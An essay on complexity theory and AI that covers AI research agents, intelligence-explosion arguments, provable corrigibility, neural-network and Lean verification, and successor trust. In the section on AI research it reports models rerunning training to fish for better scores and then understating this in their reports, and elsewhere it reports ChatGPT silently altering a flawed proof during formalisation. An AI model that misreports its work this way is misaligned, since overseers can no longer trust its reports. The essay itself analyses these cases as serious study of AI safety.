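Scott Aaronson's probability that P ≠ NP barely moved during the autumn, going from 97% to 95% and then to 96%, but his view of how soon a proof would come changed a great deal. On 24 November he said nobody knew whether a proof would come the next day, the next month or in a year. A day later, after OpenAI's lower bound for matrix multiplication, he felt that a proof was not far off. Barriers matter for the second forecast because they are evidence about how hard a proof is to find, but they are almost no evidence about whether P ≠ NP is true.

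Aaronson lowered his confidence that P ≠ NP from 97% to 95% after the refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH), which implies that he treated the news as about 1.7 times as likely if P = NP as if P ≠ NP. But if P = NP, ETH has to be false. Someone who had been 90% sure that ETH would hold if P ≠ NP should therefore have treated the refutation alone as ten times as likely if P = NP, and dropped from 97% to about 76%. Aaronson's much smaller change is still defensible because the algorithms that refuted ETH are only barely faster than exponential, which is roughly what one would expect if ETH is false but P ≠ NP. If P = NP, a much faster algorithm might have turned up instead.

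In September, Aaronson (2026) recalled in *The Age of Wonders and Terrors* that twenty years ago even his most sceptical colleagues would have agreed to start worrying about superintelligence once AI agents broke out of containment and AI solved Millennium problems. He thinks both have now happened and that people who accepted the test should accept the result. To his credit, he didn't replace the test with a harder one. Still, the test relied on the assumption that a machine able to solve such problems would also be good at most other things, including improving itself. In November, Aaronson hoped that this might be a singularity only "for our little corner of the world that involves hard math problems".

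### Does mathematical strength carry over to AI research?

Epoch AI tested whether two models could invent a training method as good as Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a recent method invented by people in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. Neither of the tested models had seen the paper that introduced SDPO. Each was given 3,000 hours of computing on specialised chips (GPUs) and a strong existing method to beat, but had no internet access (Owen and Bye, 2026, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*).

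OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 35% of SDPO's improvement, apparently by copying older methods. Its method also slowed training, and at equal training time it achieved only 15%. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%, effectively no improvement, according to the longer report of the same name by Owen (2026).

The models' reports overstated these results. Both models reran nearly identical training runs, which gave random variation more chances to produce a good score. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" but mentioned them only in passing in its final report. Two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1, had apparently learned about SDPO in training but still fell short of it. Fable 5.1 began to implement the method but gave up after several discouraging experiments, so carrying out the idea was difficult even for a model that already had it.

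In July, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) had tried less structured questions in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* They gave the central questions of two unpublished papers to agents running Claude Opus 4.8, and asked researchers who had written the papers to grade the results. One question was how to control the personas that language models adopt, and the other was how to detect that a table of new data differs from the data a model usually receives. Each agent had six days, $3,000 for its own running costs and a separate allowance of GPU time.

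The agents did all the engineering. They surveyed the literature, repaired broken computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments. But the graders rejected both papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. Kirgis and colleagues found in the logs that the agent working on personas had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. When AI reviewers criticised the basis of a paper, the agents added caveats and narrowed their claims instead of trying something else. Both agents finished with more than half of their running budget unused.

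One of the graders, Viet Nguyen, objected that an agent had tried a few signals without success and concluded that no signal of that kind could work. Lean would have rejected this step in a mathematical proof, because a few failed cases do not prove a general statement. Experimental science has no such automatic check, so someone has to judge how many failures are enough, whether the data were suitable, and whether to spend the remaining money on another attempt or a new idea.

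The difference also affects how models learn. Arora's case for a superhuman AI mathematician depended on a checker that gives a model feedback on whether its proof is correct. Kirgis and colleagues point out that a reliable judge of research quality could drive rapid progress in the same way. The AI reviewer built into the agents' set-up may be an early version of such a judge. It never accepted either paper, while an outside AI reviewing tool recommended accepting early drafts. But both papers were bad, so these results don't show whether the built-in reviewer can recognise good research or simply rejects everything.

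A model can be much better at mathematics than at AI research. Fable 5 scored 88% on the hardest tier of Epoch AI's FrontierMath benchmark, according to The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems*. It also solved five of OpenAI's ten August problems within a day, but it achieved only 2% of SDPO's improvement.

The comparison is not quite fair, because the famous mathematical results had far larger budgets. Aaronson puts the computing cost of OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof at $15 million or more, about 5,000 times what each of Kirgis and colleagues' agents could spend on running itself. Nobody has published a test of what AI research agents could do with $15 million. The samples are also tiny, with one invention in Epoch AI's study and two questions in Kirgis and colleagues'. The graders in the latter study knew that AI had written the papers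 and had already answered the questions in their own way. But a repeat of one experiment with GPT-5.6 Sol went wrong in much the same ways, so the results were not peculiar to one model.

More recent evidence is mixed. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models, including the two that then led Epoch AI's capabilities index, on real tasks from Epoch AI's work. None met the standard the organisation expects of an employee. But in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) found in November that the abilities most relevant to AI research were growing quickly and becoming harder to measure.

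For now, a proof of a famous theorem is good evidence that a model could do the parts of AI research that a computer can score, such as making an existing system run faster. It is much weaker evidence that the model could choose which experiments to run and interpret the results. This gap may close soon, and repeating these studies with new models would be a better way to find out than counting theorems.

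### Could complexity theory rule out an intelligence explosion?

In 1965 the statistician I. J. Good suggested that a machine better than people at everything, including designing machines, could design a better machine, which could design a better one still. He called this an intelligence explosion, now often called recursive self-improvement. Yampolskiy (2015) surveyed limits on computation that might restrict it. In the 2025 essay *"Intelligence" is not a technical term. Hardness is*, the investment firm Pebblebed defends a strong version of the idea that such limits apply. Complexity theory classifies problems regardless of who is solving them, so a superintelligence would face hard problems just as we do.

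The strongest form of the argument goes roughly like this:

1. To build a better AI system, one has to find better chip layouts, better ways to manage memory and better algorithms.
2. Many of these tasks are NP-hard. Arranging a circuit board involves a version of the travelling salesman problem, and allocating memory involves colouring the points of a network.
3. If P ≠ NP, no fast algorithm solves all cases of these problems. If the work doubles with each extra component, a computer a million times faster can handle only 20 more components.
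4. Approximate solutions don't provide an escape, because for many of these problems good approximations are NP-hard too.
5. So each generation of AI gains less from its extra intelligence than the one before, and progress levels off.

Commenters on an internet forum about AI risk used the Unique Games Conjecture to support step 4. One of the conjecture's consequences concerns vertex cover, the problem of choosing as few points in a network as possible so that every link has a chosen point at one end or both. A simple method is to repeatedly pick a link with neither end chosen and choose both ends. No two of the picked links share a point, and every solution needs at least one end of each, so the method never chooses more than twice the minimum. At the time, theorems ruled out only guarantees better than about 1.36 times the minimum, assuming P ≠ NP. The Unique Games Conjecture implies that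 no fast algorithm can guarantee anything better than 2. One commenter concluded that if the conjecture was true, we should doubt that recursive self-improvement would happen in general, but leaned slightly towards thinking the conjecture false.

The news on 6 October that the conjecture had been proved shouldn't make us more sceptical about recursive self-improvement, because the conjecture was just as true before anyone proved it. Vertex cover was as hard to approximate in 1970 as it is today, and since then engineers have made computers enormously faster and programs far better. The past rate of progress therefore already reflects whatever slowdown this hardness causes. The proof should change a forecast only if the forecaster was counting on a future algorithm that the theorem rules out.

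Another flaw is that step 3 concerns the worst cases, as Dean and Naibo's argument about mathematics did. Neural networks are a good counterexample. Avrim Blum and Ronald Rivest proved in 1988 that training even a network with three nodes is NP-complete, yet companies now train networks with billions of connections. The companies don't find the best possible settings, and the networks they train don't encode hard logical puzzles. Fortnow, though pessimistic about a proof, writes that P ≠ NP could similarly coexist with SAT solvers and neural networks that work well on the problems we care about. He calls the world we are entering "Optiland", where we get most of the benefits of P = NP anyway.

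Self-improvement also requires only a better design than the current one. A theorem that nobody can guarantee a vertex cover below twice the minimum does not prevent someone whose current solution is three times the minimum from finding a better one. Even where mathematicians have proved an exact limit, current methods may be far from it. Neural networks spend most of their computing on matrix multiplication, and OpenAI's lower bound applies to every algebraic algorithm for it, including any that a superintelligence might invent. For two 10,000 × 10,000 matrices, the ordinary method takes 10¹² multiplications and the lower bound is 5 × 10⁸, a difference of a factor of 2,000. Nobody knows a practical way to close more than a little of that gap, but the theorem does not rule one out.

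Other limits are tighter. OpenAI also proved in November that computing the Fourier transform, a basic tool of signal processing, takes about N√(log N) linear operations for N numbers. The standard method takes about N log N, which for a million numbers is only about 4.5 times as many, ignoring constant factors. Theorems like this can help forecasters by limiting how much a particular calculation can improve, but they don't limit AI as a whole, since designers can often use a different calculation.

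*Computation complexity of AGI design* argues that designing intelligence resembles an NP-complete problem, which evolution may have solved only by luck. We would observe that luck however rare it was, because we would not exist without it. On this view, people could go beyond human intelligence only by copying the brain and improving its easier parts. That looked more plausible before 2026. The systems that proved the Riemann hypothesis and found OpenAI's new algorithms are not copies of the brain, and they outdid human experts at tasks that had seemed to require great intelligence.

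Pebblebed's best example of hardness is cryptography, which must be hard to break in typical cases as well as the worst ones. The essay says serious people are mostly not worried that strong AI will make cryptography obsolete. But the security of nearly all ciphers depends on hardness assumptions, and in October AI systems refuted three well-known assumptions about other problems. Aaronson expects some of the coming algorithms to break encryption systems now in use. If P ≠ NP, or a slightly stronger statement, is true, secure ciphers may well exist, and no AI system could break them by calculation alone. That would limit what a superintelligence could do, but designing a better AI system does not require breaking a secure cipher.

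All these limits apply to human researchers too, so they can't show that AI research will stay at a human pace. A better objection to an intelligence explosion comes from the parts of research that AI does not speed up. In *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, Kapoor and Narayanan appeal to Amdahl's law, the rule that a computer program's slowest component limits its overall speed. Suppose AI makes 80% of the work of AI research a hundred times faster and leaves the other 20% unchanged. The whole process becomes only 4.8 times faster, and even infinitely fast AI could not make it more than 5 times faster. If AI instead makes 99% of the work a hundred times faster, the whole process becomes about 50 times faster.

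The unchanged part might be training runs that need scarce chips, experiments in the physical world, or the judgement that Kirgis and colleagues' agents lacked. None of these is a mathematically proven limit, and companies may find ways around each one. Kirgis and colleagues say they do not know how much of the work at leading AI companies is open-ended research and how much is improving a score that a computer can measure. The forecast depends heavily on that proportion, which researchers could measure.

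## What can be proved about AI systems

Alignment researchers try to make AI systems do what people intend. A superhuman prover could answer a question in this field only after someone had written it as a formal statement. For an aircraft's collision-avoidance network, one such statement is that the network never advises a left turn when another aircraft is within a given range of distances and angles. "This assistant will not harm anyone" is not a formal statement, because nobody has defined harm in a way a computer could test. Some researchers argue that even the formal questions are beyond any prover, usually relying on a theorem from Henry Gordon Rice's 1951 doctoral thesis.

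### Rice's theorem

Some properties of a program depend only on what it does, such as never printing the word FIRE. Rice proved that if some programs have such a property and others lack it, no algorithm can determine, for every program, whether it has that property. The theorem doesn't cover properties of a program's text, such as having fewer than 100 lines.

The usual proof, which *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) reproduces in an appendix, goes through the halting problem. Suppose a checker could tell whether any given program ever prints FIRE. We could then find out whether a program p halts on an input i:

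1. Write a new program t that runs p on i without printing anything, and then prints FIRE.
2. If p halts on i, t prints FIRE. If p runs forever, t never reaches that point.
3. Give t to the checker. Its answer tells us whether p halts.

Turing showed that no algorithm can decide for every p whether p halts, so the checker cannot exist. The same argument works for another property if t finishes by imitating a program that differs from a silent endless loop in whether it has that property.

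The theorem does not rule out proofs about a particular program. Some programs do have properties that cannot be proved in a standard system such as ZFC. For example, a program could search for a contradiction in ZFC and print FIRE only if it finds one. If ZFC is consistent, the program never prints FIRE, but ZFC cannot prove this. Practical software such as an autopilot would not be designed this way.

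Engineers also don't need a definite answer for every program. They can use a checker that returns either "safe" or "don't know", and discard any program it doesn't pass. Compilers for many programming languages already work this way. They reject any program that might add a number to a word, including some that never would, and programmers learn to write programs that pass.

### What the undecidability papers assume

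Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2021), in *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained*, applied this kind of reasoning to whether an arbitrary AI program would harm people. *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), from Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, objected that the argument does not rule out practical safety work. Fox (2024), in *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines*, went further and found that Rice's theorem cannot in general settle whether traits such as being contained or moral are decidable.

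*Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2025) assumes a judge, a program that reads an AI system's input and output and decides whether the output is acceptable. It then uses Turing's argument about the halting problem to prove that no verifier can tell, for every AI system, whether the judge would approve all its outputs.

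But anyone who had the judge would not need the verifier. They could run the judge on each output before releasing it, and substitute a harmless reply for any output it rejected. Melo and colleagues propose this method, which works on every system that always halts. They acknowledge that the main difficulty is defining the judge, a problem unrelated to undecidability.

They also recommend building AI systems that are certain to halt, for example with a counter that ends each run. An ordinary neural network always halts, because it performs a fixed number of operations. If its input has L bits, one could in principle test all 2^L inputs, though for a black-and-white image of 28 × 28 pixels that is about 10²³⁶ tests. Their more general conclusion, that guaranteed halting makes other properties decidable, holds only if the length of the input is also limited. Consider a system that reads a number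 n, runs a fixed program p for n steps, and prints FIRE if p has halted by then. It always halts, but we can't know whether it ever prints FIRE without knowing whether p halts.

### An agent that waits for permission

An agent is corrigible if it lets people correct it or switch it off, and if any successors it builds do the same. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) proves that no algorithm can decide whether an arbitrary agent modified by attackers will ever stop being corrigible. It also shows that an algorithm can efficiently check the agent's behaviour over a limited number of steps.

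Nayebi also designed an agent that is provably corrigible under certain assumptions. It chooses actions by a weighted sum of five scores, which are for waiting for permission, keeping the off switch working, telling the truth, avoiding irreversible effects and doing its task. Suppose the weights are 7, 5, 4, 3 and 1, and the task score lies between −1 and 1. Acting without permission lowers the score for waiting from 1 to −1, which lowers the total by 14 points. It can't improve the score for the off switch, because waiting already leaves the switch intact. It could gain at most 8 points for truthfulness, 3 for reversibility and 2 for the task, or 13 in all, so the agent always does better by waiting.

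The proof assumes that the scores measure what they are meant to and that the agent chooses the action with the highest total. If these assumptions hold only approximately, the chance of failure in a single step is at most proportional to the size of the errors. Truthfulness is also much simpler in the proof than in practice, because the agent's messages belong to a small logical language that describes the situation. The remaining problem is whether learned scores stay accurate in unfamiliar situations. This is one of the central questions of alignment, so Nayebi understates it by calling it an ordinary machine-learning task of covering enough data.

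### How much communication does alignment need?

In Nayebi (2026), *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment*, N agents, some human and some AI, exchange messages about M objectives until, with high probability, all their estimates of each objective are within ε of one another. For some objectives and initial beliefs, every method requires exchanging at least about M × N² × log(1/ε) bits, even if the agents have unlimited computing power. Nayebi concludes that encoding all human values is "inherently intractable".

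The formula does not support such a strong conclusion. For 1,000 objectives, ten agents and an ε of 1/1,000, it gives about a million bits, ignoring constant factors, which is less than a typical phone photograph. The bound becomes enormous only if the number of objectives or agents does, for example if every possible situation needs its own objective. It is also a worst-case bound, so agreeing on people's actual values might take far less communication. For agents with limited computing power, Nayebi gives a step count with trillions of digits, but this is an upper bound for one method and doesn't show that agreement requires that many steps.

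A more worrying result concerns rare failures. If a system misbehaves on one input in a billion, testers who choose inputs at random will need to try about a billion before they are likely to see a failure. Nayebi infers that reward hacking, in which a system exploits flaws in its objective, is inevitable somewhere in any large space of situations. But this argument applies only to sampling a system's behaviour, and a proof about the system's workings can cover a billion inputs at once.

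### Verifying a neural network

Most networks that researchers try to verify consist largely of ReLUs, units that calculate a weighted sum of their inputs and output it if it is positive and 0 otherwise. Here is a tiny network, adapted from an example in Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026), *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*. The inputs x and y each lie between −1 and 1. One ReLU receives x + y and outputs a, another receives x − y and outputs b, and the network outputs a + b. Can the output ever exceed 3?

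A quick method tracks only the range of each quantity. Since x + y lies between −2 and 2, a lies between 0 and 2, and so does b. The output is therefore at most 4, which doesn't answer the question. The method overlooks that a and b cannot both be 2, because a is 2 only when y = 1 and b is 2 only when y = −1. We can get an exact answer by considering which ReLUs are active:

| Active ReLUs | Output | Largest possible value |
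|---|---|---|
| both | (x + y) + (x − y) = 2x | 2 |
| only the one for x + y | x + y | 2 |
| only the one for x − y | x − y | 2 |
| neither | 0 | 0 |

So the output never exceeds 2. Two ReLUs give at most four cases, but 300 ReLUs could give 2³⁰⁰ cases, or about 10⁹⁰. Verification programs therefore calculate bounds first and split into cases only where the bounds are too loose.

Guy Katz and colleagues proved in *Reluplex* (2017) that verifying ReLU networks is NP-complete. It is at least as hard as SAT because we can turn a formula into a network, with one input between 0 and 1 for each variable. For each input x, the network adds x − ReLU(2x − 1) to its output. This is 0 when x is exactly 0 or 1, and positive in between. For each condition in the formula, such as "p or q or not r", the network adds ReLU(1 − p − q − (1 − r)). When the inputs are 0s and 1s, this is 0 if the condition holds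 and 1 if it fails. No term is negative, so the output can reach 0 exactly if some assignment makes the formula true.

As with SAT, worst-case hardness has not prevented progress on useful cases. *Reluplex* used ACAS Xu as its test case, a collision-avoidance system for aircraft whose networks each have 300 ReLUs and five inputs. Some early checks of these networks took days, and some never finished. In the 2026 verification competition, programs had 116 seconds for each check (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*). Eleven teams entered, up from eight a year earlier (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*). Two researchers spent two months using Claude to write the program that came second, and Claude did most of the work.

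The largest network in the competition, an image classifier, has 138 million parameters (adjustable numbers). Entrants had to prove that small changes to an image, to one pixel in some cases and to all of them in others, could not alter the classification. A network's inclusion does not mean that any program verified it. But *Veriphi* (2026) describes successful proofs for a network of 106 million parameters that plans the transport of aircraft parts for Airbus. For four of ten sample problems, the verifier proved that the plan still met its constraints if the details of the problem changed by up to 5%. Each proof covers only small variations on one problem, so the four proofs are far from a guarantee about the planner as a whole.

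Language models are much further from full verification. In *Towards Verifiable Transformers* (2026), researchers replaced some parts of a model about the size of OpenAI's GPT-2 (2019) with short programs. This let them verify a three-connection circuit that closes quotation marks, on a fixed set of 1,280 prompts. They state that they are not trying to verify whole language models.

Even a correct proof may not exactly describe the running system, because many verification methods assume exact arithmetic, while computer chips round their results. The competition's organisers changed their rules in 2026 partly because rounding can determine whether a borderline counterexample is real.

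### Memory safety and "does no harm"

Proofs about ordinary software have advanced faster. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (October 2026) describes a project with the company Theorem in which Claude wrote machine-checkable proofs of security properties for 123 open-source software libraries. In some cases, Claude first fixed bugs it had found. Such work used to be slow. Verifying seL4, the core of an operating system, took 20 person-years. In *Prediction*, Kleppmann (2025) had expected AI to make verification much cheaper.

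One new proof shows that single-threaded test programs built from a library for RISC-V chips cannot crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size. Roughly, a program is memory-safe if, for every such input, any address it reads or writes at any step belongs to a block of memory that it has reserved and not yet released. This definition refers only to the state of the computer, which the rules of the programming language define exactly, and it works for any number of programs.

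A definition of harm would have to describe the people involved, what happens to them and what would have happened otherwise. Looking only at the computer isn't enough, because the same warning about which cleaning products give off poisonous gas when mixed could prevent a poisoning or help someone cause one.

Even the much simpler requirement that a chatbot admit to being a machine when asked is hard to verify. One set of problems in the neural network competition is based on this requirement. A language model turns each sentence into a list of numbers, and a small network with about 4,000 parameters uses the list to classify whether the sentence asks if the chatbot is a machine. A verifier can prove that the network classifies every list in a certain region correctly, but not that the region contains the list for every way of asking the question.

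### Guaranteed safe AI

In 2024 David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse and colleagues proposed guaranteed safe AI, an approach meant to include the outside world in the proof. It requires a world model, which describes mathematically how an AI system's actions affect the world, and a specification of which effects are acceptable. A verifier then has to produce a proof, or at least a quantified guarantee, that the system meets the specification in that model. Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro had argued a year earlier that proofs of safety are the only way to control AI that matches or exceeds human abilities.

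People can check that an AI system's plan is safe without verifying the system itself. For example, a powerful but untrusted system could propose a plan for running a power grid, along with a proof that no line will overload, and a small program could check the proof before anyone carried out the plan. Rice's theorem doesn't prevent this, because the system needs proofs only for its own plans and can drop any plan it can't prove safe. The world model doesn't have to predict demand exactly, because a proof can cover a range of possible demands.

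Critics mostly object to the world model and the specification. Andrew Dickson argued in 2024 that proofs are about symbols, and that we cannot model people or living cells precisely enough, or measure their present state well enough, for proofs to protect us from the most serious threats. The verification competition provides some evidence of this modeling difficulty even for simple machines. One problem is to prove that a controller keeps a small drone stable, but it uses a neural network trained to approximate the drone's motion instead of the laws of physics. Another concerns power grids, and the researchers who proposed it concede that the changes in demand they consider do not exactly match physical laws.

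The objection is strong for an assistant that talks to millions of people, since nobody has a model of its effects on them. It is weaker for power grids and aircraft, where engineers have tested their models for decades and already rely on them to keep people safe. For these systems, a proof would remove one source of failure, but there could still be errors in the model or the specification. A better prover would do little to find those errors, because a proof can be valid even when the model it uses is wrong.

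### Can a system trust its successor?

An agent that acts only on proofs has a further problem if it wants to build a more capable successor. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff described the problem in 2013. It comes from a theorem that Martin Löb published in 1955. Let T be a theory such as PA or ZFC. If T proves "if T proves A, then A is true", then T proves A itself. This follows from Gödel's second theorem:

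1. Suppose T proves "if T proves A, then A is true", but does not prove A.
2. T plus "not A" is then consistent, because a contradiction in it would give a proof of A in T.
3. By line 1, T plus "not A" proves that T does not prove A.
4. The reasoning in line 2 is simple enough for T to carry out. So T plus "not A" proves its own consistency, which Gödel's theorem says a consistent theory of this kind cannot do.

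Suppose an agent takes an action only if a formal theory T proves that the action is safe, and it wants to build a successor that follows the same rule. It can't examine all the successor's future actions in advance, so it has to argue in general that they will be safe because T will have proved each one safe. This assumes that whatever T proves safe is safe. By Löb's theorem, T can prove this about an action only if T already proves that action safe. For the agent to trust the successor in general, T would have to prove every action safe, including the dangerous ones. So the agent can't approve a successor that is exactly as careful as itself.

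One solution researchers have suggested is for the agent to use a stronger theory than its successor, such as T plus the axiom that whatever T proves safe is safe. But the successor could then approve only agents with still weaker theories, so a fixed number of extra axioms supports only a fixed number of generations.

The agent can also trust a successor that relies only on proofs in T of up to n symbols. T can prove that no such proof reaches the false conclusion that an action is safe, by the same method that proves T has no contradiction of that size. However, this argument must itself be almost n symbols long, or longer, so the agent can't use it to approve a successor that relies on proofs much longer than the agent's own.

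A third possibility is to act on high probability instead of proof. In 2016 Scott Garrabrant and colleagues published logical induction, an algorithm that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements and, in a precise sense, learns to treat its own future probabilities as reliable. Its guarantees are asymptotic, so we can't use them to decide how far to trust it at any particular time.

Human designers can avoid part of the problem by approving the successor themselves. Suppose "safe" means that a specified event never happens in a computation. This is a universal arithmetical statement, so if ZFC is consistent and proves it, it is true. Lean's theory proves that ZFC is consistent, so someone who trusts Lean can approve an agent that acts on ZFC proofs of safety, along with all its successors that do the same. AI companies don't currently wait for proofs before training a new model, so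 Löb's theorem is an obstacle only to a possible future design.

### When a proof would be too long

A large network might have a safety property whose shortest proof is far too long to write. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a small research organisation, is looking for arguments that would support an estimate without guaranteeing it. Suppose a network does something dangerous only when two internal signals are both on, and each is on for one input in a million. If we have no reason to think the signals are related, a sensible first estimate is that both are on for one input in a trillion. If we then find both signals depend on the same unit, we may have to raise the estimate to as much as one in a million. Examining the network's wiring might reveal such a connection, which random tests would rarely detect.

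This approach works only if there are explanations for how networks behave. The mathematician Timothy Gowers has suggested that what looks like an outrageous coincidence in mathematics usually has an explanation. For example, 13 of the primes below 100 leave remainder 3 when divided by 4 and only 11 leave remainder 1, and the first group usually stays ahead as larger primes are included in the count. Mathematicians can explain this informally, but the known proof relies on the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis and other unproved assumptions.

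The Alignment Research Center's *A computational no-coincidence principle* turns the idea into a conjecture about circuits. The circuits are reversible, meaning that different inputs always give different outputs, and they act on strings of 3n bits. The question is whether any input ending in n zeros gives an output that also ends in n zeros. When n is 10, about a million inputs end in ten zeros. If the circuit scrambled strings at random, each of these would have about a 1 in 1,024 chance of giving an output ending in ten zeros, so we would expect about 1,024 to do so. The chance that none would is about 1 in 10⁴⁴⁵, so if a circuit has no such inputs, there should be a reason in its structure.

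The conjecture is that some fast checker, given a circuit and a string of advice, meets two conditions:

- For every circuit that has no such input, some reasonably short advice makes the checker accept.
- For at least 99% of random circuits, no advice makes it accept.

If NP = coNP, the conjecture is true, because the advice could be a short proof that no such input exists. It could also be true if NP and coNP differ, since the checker is allowed to wrongly accept a few circuits. The advice only has to identify some structure that random circuits almost never have.

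The conjecture still appears to be open. A March 2025 post, *amplifying the computational no coincidence conjecture*, showed that it implies much stronger versions of itself under a plausible extra assumption. A proof would show that the advice exists but not how to find it, so ARC would still need a method for finding explanations of real networks.

In *Competing with sampling*, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) explains the more concrete goal it adopted in 2025, which is to predict a network's outputs from its structure more accurately than random testing does. ARC believes that whatever random sampling can estimate, some method that uses the network's structure can estimate at least as well, and calls this the matching sampling principle. Shallow Review's *Heuristic explanations* adds that these predictions should come with a certificate of their accuracy. According to a summary of the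 talk *Low probability estimation*, methods that use a network's internals had already outperformed simple sampling at estimating rare outputs, and the researchers then turned to the theory of simpler networks with random weights.

*A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, a later overview from the Alignment Research Center, reports about 15 months of quick progress on technical problems that grew out of the principle. Networks with random weights are still far from a trained language model. The estimates also assume that inputs come from a known distribution, so an attacker who chooses the inputs could make a rare failure common.

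## Checking mathematics that people cannot follow

Nobody is likely to read all 17.4 million lines of the Lean proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis, but mathematicians can rely on the theorem because programs have checked every line. Anyone who depends on a stronger prover in this way needs to know exactly what the check covers.

### What a Lean certificate leaves unchecked

In January 2026, a project on prime numbers needed a Lean proof of an inequality containing n^(3/2), and Google DeepMind's AlphaProof quickly supplied one. But Lean had treated 3/2 as division of natural numbers, which drops the remainder, so 3/2 became 1 and n^(3/2) became n. The proof was valid, but for a different inequality. In *A small cautionary tale with autoformalization*, Tao (2026) explains that an AI coding assistant had translated the inequality and that he hadn't checked the translation carefully enough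 because it looked right. He expected that someone would have found the mistake when they tried to use the inequality later. A mistake in a project's final theorem wouldn't be caught this way, because no later step uses that theorem.

Lean's manual describes several levels of checking. Blue tick marks in the editor show that the kernel has accepted a proof, given everything the file imports. An imported file might contain the keyword *sorry*, which stands in for a missing proof, so a careful user also has Lean list the axioms behind the theorem. The strictest check uses a tool called Comparator. The user writes the statement in a separate file, and Comparator rebuilds the proof in isolation and checks that it proves exactly that statement. The user must still trust Lean's logic, the kernel and Comparator, and must have written the right statement.

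Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) shows why the list of axioms matters. Lean can speed up a calculation by running it as compiled code and trusting the answer. The security company found that, for a request for a piece of text at an extremely distant position, the compiled code returned the whole text, although the result should be empty by Lean's definition. Anything can be proved from a contradiction like this, so the editor showed blue ticks beside a tiny "proof" of Fermat's Last Theorem. The list of axioms revealed the problem because it included an extra axiom for trusting the compiler. Lean's developers have fixed the bug.

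Reading the formal statement is harder than it sounds, because a small change in wording can alter the meaning. The formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to pack spheres, involved a bound of π/√18 + c/r on the density inside a ball of radius r. In 2017 a reader noticed that the constant c could depend on the packing, whereas the intended statement needed one c for all packings (Kallel and El Louadi, *Verification abundance, adjudication scarcity*, 2026). The auditors' checklist in *Long-horizon autoformalization of a core theorem underlying MIP\* = RE* (2026) also covers extra assumptions and weakened conclusions. Another warning sign is an unexpectedly easy proof, which *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics* (2026) instructs AI auditors to look for.

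Kallel and El Louadi measured how much reading OpenAI's ten August results require. The formal proofs take up 20.6 megabytes and the statements only 55.6 kilobytes, a ratio of 379 to 1. But the statements introduce 218 new definitions instead of using those in Lean's main library, mathlib, and a reader has to compare each one with its usual meaning. For a theorem about lattices, for example, OpenAI's model wrote its own definitions of Turing machines and NP. OpenAI's records list the whole release as "agent-reviewed".

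One of the ten results refuted Alain Connes's rigidity conjecture, which concerns certain infinite groups. A critic soon objected that OpenAI's groups lacked a property that the conjecture requires. Kallel and El Louadi treat this dispute as one that Lean could not settle, but they found that the formal statement includes the property, defined in the standard way. In that case Lean had already checked it, and the critic could be right only if Lean's kernel had failed. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *A Human Audit of OpenAI's AI-Generated Mathematical Proofs*, report that another mathematician, with AI assistance, has since refuted the conjecture with a separate example. Their own review project produced 18 assessments of the ten results, and no confirmed error in a main result remained. One reviewer reported an error in the quantum proof but withdrew the report after discovering that software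 had dropped a bar above a symbol when extracting the text from a PDF.

Kallel and El Louadi argue that no machine can certify that a formal statement means what people intended. A formal comparison would need a formal version of the intention, and someone would then have to check that version too. This rules out a proof that the two match, but an AI system can still judge the match informally, as a person would. *What Has Actually Been Proved?* (2026) presents a tool that uses a language model to do this. The user then has to decide how far to trust the model's judgement.

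### When the paper and the Lean proof differ

A Lean proof of a theorem does not show that the accompanying paper is correct. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, gave ChatGPT a bad proof that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. The proof wrongly factorised the polynomial as (x − 1)(x + 1)², which is negative at x = 0. When asked to translate the proof into Lean, ChatGPT silently used the correct factorisation, (x − 1)²(x + 1), and Lean accepted the result.

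Bastounis and colleagues found similar differences between the paper and Lean versions of OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof. In one of the paper's lemmas, bounding the first m derivatives of a solution requires bounds on the first m + 4 derivatives of the function it is computed from. The closest lemma in the Lean version requires m + 5. This weaker lemma was enough for the Lean proof because the functions involved have derivatives of every order. Elsewhere, the paper cites a published theorem that the Lean proof doesn't need because it uses a different argument. Bastounis and colleagues agree that the Lean code establishes the final theorem, and they don't say that the paper is wrong. They argue that anyone who wants to reuse one of the paper's lemmas has to check it separately.

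They also prove that resolving the ambiguities in mathematical prose is, in general, harder than the halting problem. Like Rice's theorem, this result applies to a general method, here one that would work on every possible text, while a reader has to interpret only the text at hand.

Formalisation can still expose real mistakes in a paper. Several AI systems reviewed a draft of *An equidistribution conjecture for quotient-closed and submodule-closed subcategories* (2026), and none of them noticed gaps in two of its arguments. GPT-5.6 Sol found the gaps on its second day of translating the paper into Lean, and then repaired them.

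### Checking a sum without adding it up

Lean has to process every line of a proof. Interactive proofs, in which a checker questions an untrusted prover, can require far less work from the checker. The main technique, the sum-check protocol, led to the non-relativizing results described earlier. A small example shows how it works.

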